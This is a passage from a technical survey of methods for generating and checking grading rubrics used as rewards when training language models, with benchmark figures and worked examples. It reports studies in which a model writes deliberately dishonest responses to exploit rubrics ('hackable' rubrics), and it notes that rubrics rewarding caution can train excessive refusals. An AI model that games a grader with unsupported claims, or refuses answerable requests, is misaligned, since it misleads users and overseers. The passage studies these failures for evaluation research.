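The researchers tested GPT-4o as a judge with different rubrics on two benchmarks, JudgeBench and PPE. JudgeBench contains difficult pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. PPE contains 10,200 choices from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two answers to their own requests, so it reflects requesters' judgments more closely than JudgeBench does.

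| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench accuracy (%) | PPE accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the request alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| RRD, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Rubrics written from the request alone made GPT-4o a much worse judge than it was without a rubric. Such rubrics helped considerably in RaR's experiment, but its test, HealthBench, scores responses with rubrics, whereas here the judge has to pick the response that is better overall. Using sample responses as well to write the rubrics solved the problem on JudgeBench but not on PPE, where only RRD did better than no rubric.

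The improvement carried over to training. On BiGGen Bench, a general test of open-ended answers, Qwen3-4B scored 77.9% before training, 79.2% after training with ordinary rubrics based on sample responses, and 82.8% after training with RRD.

RRD depends heavily on good samples. Replacing Gemini with the small Llama model for half of them lowered accuracy on JudgeBench from 73.3% to 60.3%. RLCF could use weak responses because they helped identify ways a response can fail, but RRD relies on differences among responses that already get the basics right.

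The filter based on the weak model is probably the step most likely to remove criteria that matter to the requester. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when people prefer caution, brevity or an admission of uncertainty, and recommend disabling it or making exceptions in those cases. If GPT-4o explains blockchain at length and Llama explains it briefly, the filter could remove a criterion that asks for brevity, even if the grandparents need a short explanation. Too much splitting can also produce criteria that reflect stylistic quirks of the eight samples.

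### Probing a draft for gaps

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, also compare strong and weak models, but they add a search for things the rubric has missed. Their system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates GPT-5.1's responses from those of Llama-3.1-8B. It then adds criteria in four steps:

1. It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
2. It breaks the request into separate requirements and checks that the rubric covers each one.
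3. It generates deliberately poor responses that the rubric may fail to penalize. A reviewer model, which doesn't see the rubric, lists their defects, and the system turns these into criteria.
4. It writes a response intended to satisfy every criterion, and the reviewer lists what a good answer would still need.

Finally, the system removes criteria that favour the weaker model or that an evasive response could meet. It can then repeat the additions and removals.

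The last two steps are the most distinctive. A response to the grandparents' request could be correct, use plain words and include an everyday comparison, and still run to 3,000 words. No criterion covers length, but a reviewer who sees only the request and the response may well notice it.

Tkachenko and colleagues ranked eight responses to each task, once with a generated rubric and once with an expert's. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.359 for the first drafts and 0.362 after the first two additions. The poor responses raised it to 0.388, the search for omissions to 0.395, and the removals to 0.408. A second round raised it to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for RRD. These correlations are based on rankings of responses to the same task, so they are more relevant to GRPO than RubricRAG's correlations are, and the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

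Checking the request for uncovered requirements didn't raise the average. GPT-5.1 apparently covers most stated requirements on the first attempt, and examining flawed responses is a better way to find what it misses.

Training Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench with Rubricon's rubrics produced a final score 4.5% higher, in relative terms, than training with RRD's. Rubricon's advantage was much less clear on human preferences. On RubricBench, it scored only 0.5 points higher than an agent that was free to write rubrics in any way, a difference well within the margin of error.

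Looking for omissions could make rubrics favour ever longer answers. A model asked what is missing from an explanation of blockchain can always suggest something, such as how mining works. Removing criteria at the end might not help, because strong models tend to include more detail, which would make the extra criterion look useful. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that the finished rubrics always be reviewed by human experts, who can catch factual errors and irrelevant demands.

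### Rewriting the request

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) change the request itself in *QUBRIC*. They argue that a request such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for any rubric to cover, so the criteria end up vague.

QUBRIC first collects answers from four strong models and extracts their key points. It picks one or two of these points and writes a realistic scenario in which they form the only correct core answer. A strong model and the policy then both respond to the scenario, and a generator turns the differences between their responses into criteria. QUBRIC keeps only scenarios on which the policy's pass rate is between 20% and 50%, because the policy learns little from very easy or very hard ones.

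A criterion should contain the knowledge needed for grading. If it asks only for "a scientifically accurate explanation", the judge has to know the science. A criterion saying that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding lets the judge simply check whether the response gives that explanation.

| Original request | Rewritten scenario | Something the rubric requires |
|---|---|---|
| What testosterone level is safe for men | A sports doctor finds a level of 1,450 ng/dL in an Olympic powerlifter | Ruling out natural causes |
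| How to use machine learning for trading | A trader's model does well on past data but loses money in live trading | Recognizing that future data leaked into training |
| Build a form for editing a user profile | The form belongs to a healthcare application subject to US privacy law | Encrypting sensitive fields |

Simply asking a model to narrow the request worked badly. Its narrowed version of the testosterone question asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. All four of the policy's sample responses then failed all six criteria, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. With the powerlifter scenario, 10 of the 13 criteria distinguished between the responses.

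Training with QUBRIC raised a Qwen2.5-32B model's score on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard from 71.0 to 76.5, whereas training with rubrics for the original requests lowered it to 68.6. The QUBRIC-trained model also gained an average of 6.3 points across three tests of legal, moral and narrative reasoning, but its score on IFEval, which tests exact format rules, fell from 84.0 to 82.3.

Rewriting the requests preserves their original intent less well. A question about safe testosterone levels became one from a doctor investigating an athlete, and a request for a form now requires encryption. Zhang and colleagues write that the key points preserve the intent of the original task, and their prompt tells the model only to narrow the request. The later checks test whether the key points answer the new question and whether the scenario gives the answer away, has consistent constraints and is difficult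 enough. But none of them compares the new question with what the requester wanted to know.

A rubric can check whether an output preserves the user's intent. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes a rubric for rewritten search queries. One criterion, with a weight of 0.35, is whether the new query keeps the user's real need without drifting to another question or becoming too narrow.

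QUBRIC's rubrics can still be fair to the rewritten questions, so the policy doesn't lose reward for good answers to the original ones. But it misses practice with vague requests. For example, it can't learn from the powerlifter scenario to ask for a man's age or test results before answering.

### Changing the criteria during training

A rubric written before training can't anticipate every fault the policy will develop. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) start with human-written criteria and add to them at every training step. They sample eight responses from the current policy and eight from an earlier version. The model o3-mini compares them in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria, about eight per request after duplicates are removed.

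They justify this with a bound on the error in each training step. The true reward depends on the criteria in the rubric and on others that are missing from it, whose weights form the vector $w_I$. If $g_U$ is the gradient (the direction in which training changes the policy) under the true reward and $g_R$ the gradient under the rubric, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\|_2 \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\|w_I\|_1$$

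Adding criteria to the rubric shrinks the bound only if they belong to the true reward, and a wrong criterion introduces a new error.

One of the researchers' examples shows how that could happen. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards mentioning that limewater turns milky. One response adds that only carbon dioxide does this. The researchers treat this addition as a desirable quality missing from the rubric, but it is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A new criterion that rewarded it would train the policy to make a false claim.

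Training with the added criteria improved results by up to 8% over the fixed human-written rubrics. But in a later comparison on medical questions, *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the method did far worse than fixed rubrics with a 4-billion-parameter model and about equally well with an 8-billion-parameter one.

EvoRubrics trains the rubric generator together with the policy. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the generator writes several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric's reward has four equally weighted parts: how widely it spreads the answers' scores, how varied its criteria are, how closely it resembles a reference rubric, and how much the answers improve, as measured by the reference rubric, when the policy uses the new rubric to revise them.

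Ding and colleagues also tried a version without reference rubrics. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Training | HealthBench Hard (%) | FollowBench, all constraints met (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 47.8 |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics with reference rubrics | 36.6 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0 | 34.5 |

Without the reference, the medical score remained high, but the policy became much worse at following ordinary instructions. This was partly because an initial round of supervised training had already lowered the FollowBench score to 38.8%. Only the version with references recovered from that loss.

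The reward for spreading scores gives the generator credit for any difference between answers, even one nobody cares about, which suggests one reason to keep a reference. A criterion about mentioning Bitcoin could receive as much reward as one about accuracy. Ding and colleagues report that the generator without a reference drifted towards safety, a prominent topic in the medical training data. They ran each experiment only once, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

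### Checklists from completed conversations

When a request takes many turns and several tools, a good next step depends on what has already happened, so it is hard to write the whole rubric in advance. *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) writes it afterwards, starting from synthetic conversations between a user and an assistant that can call tools. For each turn, GPT-5 reads the user's message, the tool calls and the assistant's reply, infers what the user intended, and writes yes/no items. Each item has a weight, a condition for passing, and a pointer to the passage that supports it. This costs about ten cents per conversation.

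During training, a language model simulates the tools, and after each step a judge marks the items that the policy has met. The user's messages stay as they were in the original conversation, so the next one might no longer make sense after some failures. CM2 therefore makes some items strict and ends the conversation if the policy fails one.

In one item's conversation, the user has a $500 payment target for a van and apparently also wants a social-media caption if the van meets it. The van is too expensive, so the item requires the policy to suggest a cheaper option and not write the caption. The target is the user's, but the item points to the assistant's reply, which recommends cheaper alternatives. The item therefore doesn't show whether the user asked for alternatives or the assistant volunteered them. The item is strict, so a policy that reported the problem and asked how to proceed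 would fail, and the conversation would end.

The checklist therefore mixes one assistant's understanding of the user's request with that assistant's way of carrying it out. The benchmark results suggest that it captures more than the assistant's exact actions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.4% on τ²-Bench, a test of customer-service tasks, after learning to imitate the conversations, and 26.8% after training with the checklists. On ToolSandbox, another test of tool use, its score rose from 55.3 to 68.2. But the users in the training conversations were synthetic, so no one could confirm that a checklist item matched what they wanted.

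A developer could reduce the problem by giving a second model only the user's messages and the tool results, then making optional any rubric item the model can't derive from them. The requirement not to write a caption would probably stay mandatory, but the requirement to suggest a cheaper van might not.

### Which method suits which request

When a request has explicit constraints, such as five to eight hikes listed in order of length, a developer can take the criteria directly from the text and check as many as possible with a program. A strong generator already finds most stated requirements, so elaborate refinement of the rubric will probably add little. Rewriting the request is a poor choice here, since the constraints are what the requester asked for. For requests that involve tool use over several turns, CM2's checklists are useful, but only items that follow from the user's own messages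 and the tool results should be strict.

When a request needs expert knowledge, the simplest source is a trustworthy reference answer. If the developer has expert rubrics for similar requests, they can retrieve criteria from those instead. The developer then needs to check the retrieved criteria for duplicates, negative points for good behaviour, and details specific to someone else's situation. After that, they can use Rubricon's probing to look for gaps before an expert reviews the rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* also recommends that experts grade new samples from time to time, in case a rubric that worked on the first sample fails on a wider range of requests.

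The choice is hardest for open-ended requests. For improving a model's general reasoning, good evidence supports QUBRIC. If the model has to serve people who type vague requests, the developer should keep those requests and use RRD or Rubricon to find the differences between good responses. The developer should also exempt criteria about length, tone and caution from any filter that assumes the stronger model is right, and keep criteria added during training tied to a human-written rubric. For a request like the grandparents', where the answer depends on facts only the requester knows, the rubric could also reward a short clarifying question.

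## Where generated rubrics misread the request

Every method of generating rubrics relies on a model to work out what a request requires. *RubricBench*, from March 2026, tests how well models do this by comparing their rubrics with ones that people wrote for the same requests. It covers stated requirements and implied ones, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly visitors.

The benchmark contains 1,147 requests, each with two responses and a label showing which one people preferred. The researchers selected them from existing collections, including HelpSteer3 and PPE. About 37% are general chat requests, coding and science account for about 24% each, and the rest test instruction following and safety.

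The researchers kept only difficult pairs of responses, which were those where the request combined several requirements, the worse response looked better on the surface, or a correct judgment required checking the reasoning behind the final answer. The worse response might look better because, for example, it was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had neater formatting, or had a more confident tone.

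Nine expert annotators produced the human rubrics. For each request, two of them independently wrote yes/no criteria without seeing the responses. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists and kept only the consensus criteria. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

### The same judge with different rubrics

Each model had to choose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would score 50%.

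| Judge | Human rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human minus own (points) | No rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 60.4 | 22.1 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 84.2 | 59.3 | 24.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.3 | 58.0 | 27.3 | 56.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.7 | 56.4 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.9 | 54.6 | 28.3 | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.4 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84.9 | 57.8 | 27.1 | 38.8 |

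Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3.1 points from writing its own rubric, and another 22.1 when given the human-written one. The researchers call this second difference the rubric gap, and it is similar for the other models. Two models scored well below 50% without a rubric, presumably because the researchers chose many pairs in which the worse response looks better.

The researchers also had two people judge 100 of the pairs. They chose the preferred response 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54% on the same pairs. Even people made many wrong choices when following the generated rubrics, so a better judge would not have solved the problem. Some errors do come from judging, though, because models sometimes misapply a correct rubric.

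Using more computation to generate the rubrics didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics per request instead of 4, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Gemini's accuracy went from 58.0% to 58.6% after one round of refinement and was 58.2% after two, but it reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen criteria from the human rubric. This suggests that a couple of important criteria help more than a long list that may omit them.

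Generated rubrics did worst on safety requests. With rubrics generated by several methods, Gemini 3 Flash chose the preferred response only 25% to 29% of the time, compared with about 90% with human rubrics. One request, which the annotators considered fetishistic, was for a graphic description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the generated one checks for the requested sensory details.

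The setup partly explains this low accuracy. There are only about 80 safety pairs, and *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 50% for the same model with its own rubrics. Calling the singer example a misreading is also odd, because the user did want those details. The human rubric adds a rule about what a model should refuse, and a developer could supply that rule directly instead of hoping the generator infers it.

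### Counting missing and extra criteria

To see what the generated rubrics had got wrong, the researchers compared them with the human ones criterion by criterion. They used two measures:

$$\text{rubric recall} = \frac{\text{human criteria with a generated match}}{\text{all human criteria}}$$

$$\text{unmatched share} = \frac{\text{generated criteria without a human match}}{\text{all generated criteria}}$$

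A language model decided which criteria matched. Two criteria counted as a match only if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses, so a vaguer version of a human criterion didn't count. In a sample of 200 generated criteria, the model agreed with human experts 79% of the time.

| Method of generating the rubric | Average number of criteria | Rubric recall (%) | Unmatched share (%) |
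|---|---|---|---|
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |

OpenRubric writes an average of 15.4 criteria, of which about 4 match a criterion in the human rubric and about 11 do not. If the human rubric has five criteria, a recall of 47.5% means that OpenRubric covers two or three of them, so some of its matching criteria must cover the same point.

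Much of the unmatched share, which the researchers call the "hallucination rate", follows from the length of the lists. If a 15-item rubric matched all five human criteria once each, ten of its items, or 67%, would still be unmatched, which is close to OpenRubric's 72.6%. The recall is more worrying, because OpenRubric missed more than half of the human criteria despite having enough items to cover each one three times.

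An unmatched criterion may also be valid. The annotators wanted a short list of essentials, and the reviewer removed anything without consensus. If only one of the two annotators thought an explanation for grandparents should include an everyday comparison, the human rubric could end up without it. A generated criterion requiring the comparison would then be unmatched, although many requesters would welcome one.

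*RubricBench* includes another analysis that better estimates how many criteria are invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to the request, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (explicitly requested or fundamental). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. It also rated 13.7% of the generated criteria as both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. These ratings suggest that far fewer than 70% of generated criteria are invented, although Claude Haiku 4.5 may miss some of the same problems as the models that generated the criteria.

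### An impossible request and an incomplete one

One requester asked for generic Java code that would convert SQL queries to MongoDB queries and "handle all the cases". SQL has too many features and dialects for this to be realistic. The human rubric requires the response to say so, define which queries it supports, and provide code for those.

The generated rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement that a response can meet. It also requires the JSqlParser library and a particular way of organizing the code, neither of which the requester mentioned. One response offers a partial converter and falsely claims that it handles everything. The other explains that full coverage isn't feasible and proposes a converter for a limited set of queries. The first response scores higher under the generated rubric.

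The requester may have used "all the cases" loosely to mean the usual kinds of query. The human rubric also works for that reading, because the requester can check whether a response's list of supported queries includes the usual ones.

An honest statement of limits isn't enough by itself, however, so a good rubric for an impossible request still has to require the part that is possible. In its analysis of judging errors, *RubricBench* describes two responses to what appears to be the same request. One attempts the conversion, but its code doesn't compile. The other compiles but leaves the conversion as comments, and the researchers treat choosing it as a mistake.

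In the other case, the whole request is "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". It leaves out the interest rate and whether the money is a single deposit. The answer depends mostly on the rate. A single deposit with interest compounded yearly would grow to about 291,000 at 3% and about 519,000 at 5%.

The human rubric requires the response to notice the missing information, ask for it, and avoid a specific calculation based on guesses. The generated rubric checks whether the arithmetic is correct for whatever rate the response assumes, so a response that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

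The human rubric may also be too strict here. A response could explain that the rate is missing, show the results at 3% and 5% as examples, and ask which rate applies. Many people would find that more useful than the question alone, but it breaks that rubric's rule against calculating with guessed numbers. This response would pass the generated rubric, but so would an unexplained guess.

### Sorting the errors

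These cases contain several errors that call for different repairs.

| Error | Example | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Invented requirement | JSqlParser for a requester who named no library | Delete the criterion |
| Missed implied requirement | No criterion on plain language in an explanation for grandparents | Add the criterion |
| Excessive strictness | One fixed way of organizing the code when several would work | State the goal and allow any suitable method |
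| False premise accepted | Full marks only for code that handles every SQL query | Require the response to correct the premise |
| Missing information filled in | Marks for correct arithmetic at a guessed interest rate | Reward asking, or labelling assumptions clearly |

Sun and colleagues describe a real example in which automatically selected criteria missed an implied requirement. A user gives a model a self-introduction for graduate school and asks it to polish the text. One response lists four suggestions, and the other returns the full revised text. The suggestions rank higher under the automatic criteria because of their clear bullet points. The human rubric requires a revised self-introduction, which is what the user needed, rather than an analysis.

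*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies rubric failures more generally. Three experts at a time examined 85 rubrics from five sources, including the AdvancedIF benchmark and the checklists used in RLCF, and wrote down what was wrong with them. GPT-5.2 proposed a first set of categories from these critiques, and the experts revised it over four rounds until they found no new types of failure.

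| Failure in RIFT | Meaning | Human-written rubrics (%) | Generated rubrics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6 | 86.7 |
| Non-atomic | Combines several requirements in one criterion | 26.3 | 60.0 |
| Ungrounded | Requires a factual check without the facts or method for it | 42.1 | 46.7 |
| Misaligned or rigid | Grades the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63.2 | 20.0 |
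| Missing criteria | Leaves out an expected requirement | 47.4 | 36.7 |
| Redundant | Counts the same requirement more than once | 26.3 | 23.3 |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to responses of different quality | 21.1 | 40.0 |
| Hackable | Allows a top score without a good response | 0.0 | 13.3 |

Most of the errors in the SQL and savings cases fall under "misaligned or rigid", a category that covers wrong assumptions and penalties for reasonable caveats. The experts found this failure three times as often in human-written rubrics as in generated ones. Human-written rubrics were also somewhat more likely to miss a requirement.

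That doesn't mean models understand requests better than people do, because the human-written and generated rubrics came from different datasets with different kinds of request. The samples may also have been small, since the percentages are consistent with only 19 human-written rubrics and 30 generated ones. The experts agreed less often about this category than about any other.

In AdvancedIF, the person who wrote each request also wrote its rubric. A criterion that an outside expert calls "rigid" may therefore be a bad criterion, or it may reflect a preference that the writer didn't express in the request.

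Qi and colleagues later revised RIFT to separate misaligned criteria from rigid ones, drop the low-signal category, and add one for badly chosen weights. A panel rated how necessary each criterion was in 60 human-written rubrics. Of the 48 rubrics whose weights could be compared with these ratings, 10 tended to give more weight to less necessary criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) has since applied RIFT to medical benchmarks.

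A model can detect some of these failures automatically. On 50 rubrics labelled by experts, GPT-5.2 achieved F1 scores of 0.86 for subjective wording, 0.75 for misaligned or rigid criteria, and 0 for hackable rubrics. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. Reading a rubric seems to be a poor way to find out whether a bad response could score well on it, at least for this model. Grading such a response with the rubric is a more direct test.

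### Different rubrics for the same request

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did test such responses, and with newer generators. Each request comes with a small set of documents and demands a conclusion they don't support, because the premise is false or the evidence is missing or contradictory. Eleven models each wrote a rubric for every request using the same prompt, which gave no hint that anything was wrong.

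Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote a response designed to score as highly as possible, whether or not it was honest. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this response and an honest one against the rubric. Finally, Opus 5 checked the designed response against a list of claims that the evidence ruled out. A rubric failed if the designed response made an unsupported claim and scored at least as high as the honest one.

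One request asks for a single, definitive probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection, so they provide no such probability. Claude Sonnet nevertheless wrote a rubric that gives 20 of its 100 points for the answer "0.0%", reasoning that no trials means no effect. It gives another 15 points for expressing no uncertainty. A response that gave 0.0% as the probability scored 100, and the honest response, which explained why the documents give no figure, scored 36.

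The requester demanded one percentage and no hedging, so some of the criteria that penalized the honest response came from the request. A generator can follow the stated instructions closely and still produce a rubric that rewards a false answer.

| Rubric generator | Failures on 150 requests (%) | Failures on 45 especially difficult requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10 | 42 |
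| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17 | 69 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26 | 82 |

The choice of generator can matter a great deal. For more than half of the difficult requests, Opus 5 wrote a rubric that passed and Haiku 4.5 wrote one that failed. Two policies trained on the same requests with rubrics from different generators could therefore learn opposite lessons about admitting ignorance. A single model can also write different rubrics for the same request. In Tkachenko and colleagues' tests, the draft chosen from GPT-5.1's five attempts had about 21 criteria on average, and the rejected drafts supplied about three more. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) also compares several newer generators on the same health questions.

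The exact failure rates are uncertain. When Qin and colleagues changed only the final check, the failure rate for one generator's 45 rubrics rose from 33.3% to 75.6% with one alternative check and to 66.7% with another. Opus 5 was one of the generators tested, and it also wrote and checked the designed responses, which could have affected its own result. The difficult requests were chosen because at least two of three reference generators had failed on them, so failure rates on them are high by design.

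Rubrics based on the list of supported and unsupported claims never failed on the 45 difficult requests, so good rubrics for these requests are possible if the writer knows what the evidence supports. Adding safety guidance to the generator's prompt did not make its rubrics as reliable.

### What happens on easier requests and with newer models

The rubric gap of 22 to 28 points comes from pairs that the researchers chose for their difficulty, so it doesn't show how often generated rubrics fail on ordinary requests. Liu and Wang (2026) give a rough idea in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote rubrics from the requests alone and scored both responses in 41,388 preference pairs not selected for difficulty. The preferred response scored higher in 73% of the pairs and lower in about 20%, and the rest were ties or invalid outputs. The 20% includes judging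 errors and questionable preference labels as well as bad rubrics.

Sun and colleagues found that rubrics can even hurt performance on easier pairs. Across three general benchmarks, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. The model's overall judgment was already usually right on these benchmarks, and the criteria it generated apparently distracted from that judgment.

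Newer models and more elaborate methods have made little difference on the difficult pairs. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% on RubricBench without a rubric and 60.3% with one it generated itself. Tkachenko and colleagues reached 59.8% after two rounds of refinement with GPT-5.1, even though they counted only pairs in which the two rubric scores differed clearly. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, the newest generators generally failed less often, which is more encouraging, but those results measure a different ability.

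Sun and colleagues nearly closed the gap with human rubrics by using human preferences. Their method, Support Vector Rubrics, learned about 1,000 general criteria from about 36,600 pairs of responses in HelpSteer3. For each new request, it selects six criteria and assigns them learned weights. With these, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for the human rubrics. On safety requests, it scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human rubrics.

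HelpSteer3 is also one of the sources of RubricBench, so the method may have benefited from learning the same annotators' preferences. The researchers removed training examples that overlapped with the test text, but that doesn't remove the shared preferences. Most of the gain also depends on the weights. With equal weights, the selected criteria scored only 64.3%.

The learned criteria and the human rubrics were almost equally accurate, but they disagreed on 27% of the pairs, and each was right on about half of those. In one pair, the user wants a polite email saying that they have no partners yet and will follow up later. A human rubric about completeness favours a longer email with topics the user didn't ask for, while the learned criteria correctly favour the short one. Human rubrics can therefore contain the same kind of error as generated ones. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) also notes that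 some expert rubrics for financial research list many facts the user didn't ask for.

The importance of weights suggests that generators may often produce the right criteria but fail to identify which ones matter. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested this on four tasks in which a model reviews documents for a company acquisition or a major contract. They used GPT-5.6-sol to generate a large pool of candidate criteria, which covered 87.6% of the criteria in expert rubrics. When they ranked the pool automatically, without the expert rubrics, the top 60 covered only 34.9%, although a different 60 would have covered the full 87.6%.

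That result is partly due to a crude ranking method, which favours criteria that resemble many others in the pool. It therefore ranks near-duplicates high and unusual but important criteria low. GPT-5.6-sol also judged which criteria matched, and no human checked its judgments. The experiment shows that generating more candidates won't help without a good way to choose among them, but it doesn't show that a model couldn't choose better.

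One way to teach a generator what matters is to train it on human preferences. Liu and Wang rewarded a generator when its rubrics gave the preferred response a higher score. The rubrics became better at predicting preferences but agreed less with expert rubrics. Accuracy on response pairs is therefore an incomplete test of whether the criteria reflect the request.

### A check before training

These cases suggest a check that developers could run on a sample of requests before training. There is more evidence for its individual parts than for the check as a whole.

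A person or model that didn't write the rubric first lists what the request requires, then labels each criterion as stated, implied or invented. A stated criterion corresponds to words in the request. An implied one needs a reason based on the request, as when a mention of "grandparents" supports a criterion for plain language. A criterion with neither is invented, and the developer should delete it or make it optional. Any listed requirement that the rubric doesn't cover may need a new criterion. People sometimes revise their criteria after they see responses, so it helps to repeat the labelling once some are available.

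Labels alone wouldn't catch every error. In the ivermectin case, the demands for one percentage and no hedging are both stated, and together they lower the honest response's score. The next step is therefore to score some responses with the rubric. One should be an honest refusal, correction or clarifying question, as the case requires. Another should be a polished wrong answer, preferably from a strong model that has read the rubric and tries to exploit it.

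Suppose a generated rubric for the savings request gives 5 points for a final amount, 3 for correct arithmetic and 2 for showing the formula. A revised rubric might give 5 points for saying the rate is missing, 3 for asking about it or labelling any figures as examples, and 2 for having no arithmetic errors.

| Response | Generated rubric (of 10) | Revised rubric (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for the interest rate | 0 | 10 |
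| Assumes 3% without saying so and presents the result, with the formula, as the answer | 10 | 2 |
| Says that the rate is missing and shows correct examples at 3% and 5%, with the formula | 10 | 10 |

The generated rubric fails because the guess beats the question. The revised one corrects this without penalizing the useful examples.

The developer should also test an answerable version of the request, such as the savings from a single deposit of 120,000 over 30 years at 3%, compounded yearly. The rubric should score a response that does this calculation above one that asks for the rate. A rubric that always rewards caution would teach the policy to refuse too often, and Qin and colleagues include 48 answerable requests in their benchmark for a similar reason.

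A person should confirm which responses are honest and which are wrong for at least part of the sample, because automatic checks can disagree widely, as they did in *ImpossibleRubrics*. If the wrong response still scores higher than the honest one after the rubric is revised, the developer can write the rubric by hand or leave the request out of training.

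## Scoring each criterion with a model judge

Even a rubric that passes every check before training can produce a bad reward if the judge misapplies it. Developers have to decide whether to give the judge one criterion at a time or the whole rubric, whether it should output a yes/no verdict or a score, how many times to run it, and which criteria to check with a program instead.

### One criterion per call or the whole rubric

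Scoring a response takes the least compute when the judge receives the whole rubric and returns all the verdicts in one call. A separate call for each criterion takes more compute, but it makes the judge's assessment of one quality less likely to affect its verdict on another.

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, compared the two approaches. Their benchmark contains 3,486 tests, each with a request, a real model's response and one criterion that the response either meets or doesn't. The criteria come from existing benchmarks, almost two-thirds of them from AdvancedIF, and people wrote or checked them all. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results on a sample of the tests:

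| What the judge does | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | GPT-4.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rubric, verdicts only | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole rubric, reasons before verdicts | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion per call, verdict only | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion per call, reasons before verdict | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Separate calls and written reasons also brought different judges' scores closer together. When three judges scored the same responses from a small model against the whole rubric at once, without writing reasons, the share of constraints judged satisfied ranged from 55% with GPT-5.1 to 80% with GPT-4o. With separate calls and reasons, the three judges' figures ranged from 62% to 74%.

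The benchmark's construction probably exaggerates the benefit of separate calls. Four models first judged whole rubrics, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which they disagreed. The same models then judged each of those criteria in a separate call. If they now agreed, their verdict became the correct answer for a test in the Easy set. If not, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' reasons, and any verdict they both supported became the correct answer for a test in the Hard set. Every test therefore uses a criterion on which the models disagreed when judging whole rubrics, and the Easy answers come from separate calls.

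A comparison based on human labels suggests a smaller difference. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested three low-priced language models on nine sets of human judgments, both with a separate call for each criterion and with the whole rubric in one call. They compared each model's accuracy with that of Jev, a specialised model. Of the 27 differences from Jev, 8 were significant with separate calls and 7 with whole rubrics. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, although the number of calls increased by much more than that.

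The total cost can still be large. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending $130.06 on 5,586 single-criterion verdicts on long research reports, or about 2.3 cents per verdict, with the work shared between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. At that rate, scoring a group of 16 responses against a rubric of 7.5 criteria, as in RaR, would take 120 verdicts and cost about $2.80 for one request at one training step. Shorter responses would cost less to judge, but the expense helps explain why developers often train with small judges.

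### Yes or no, or a score

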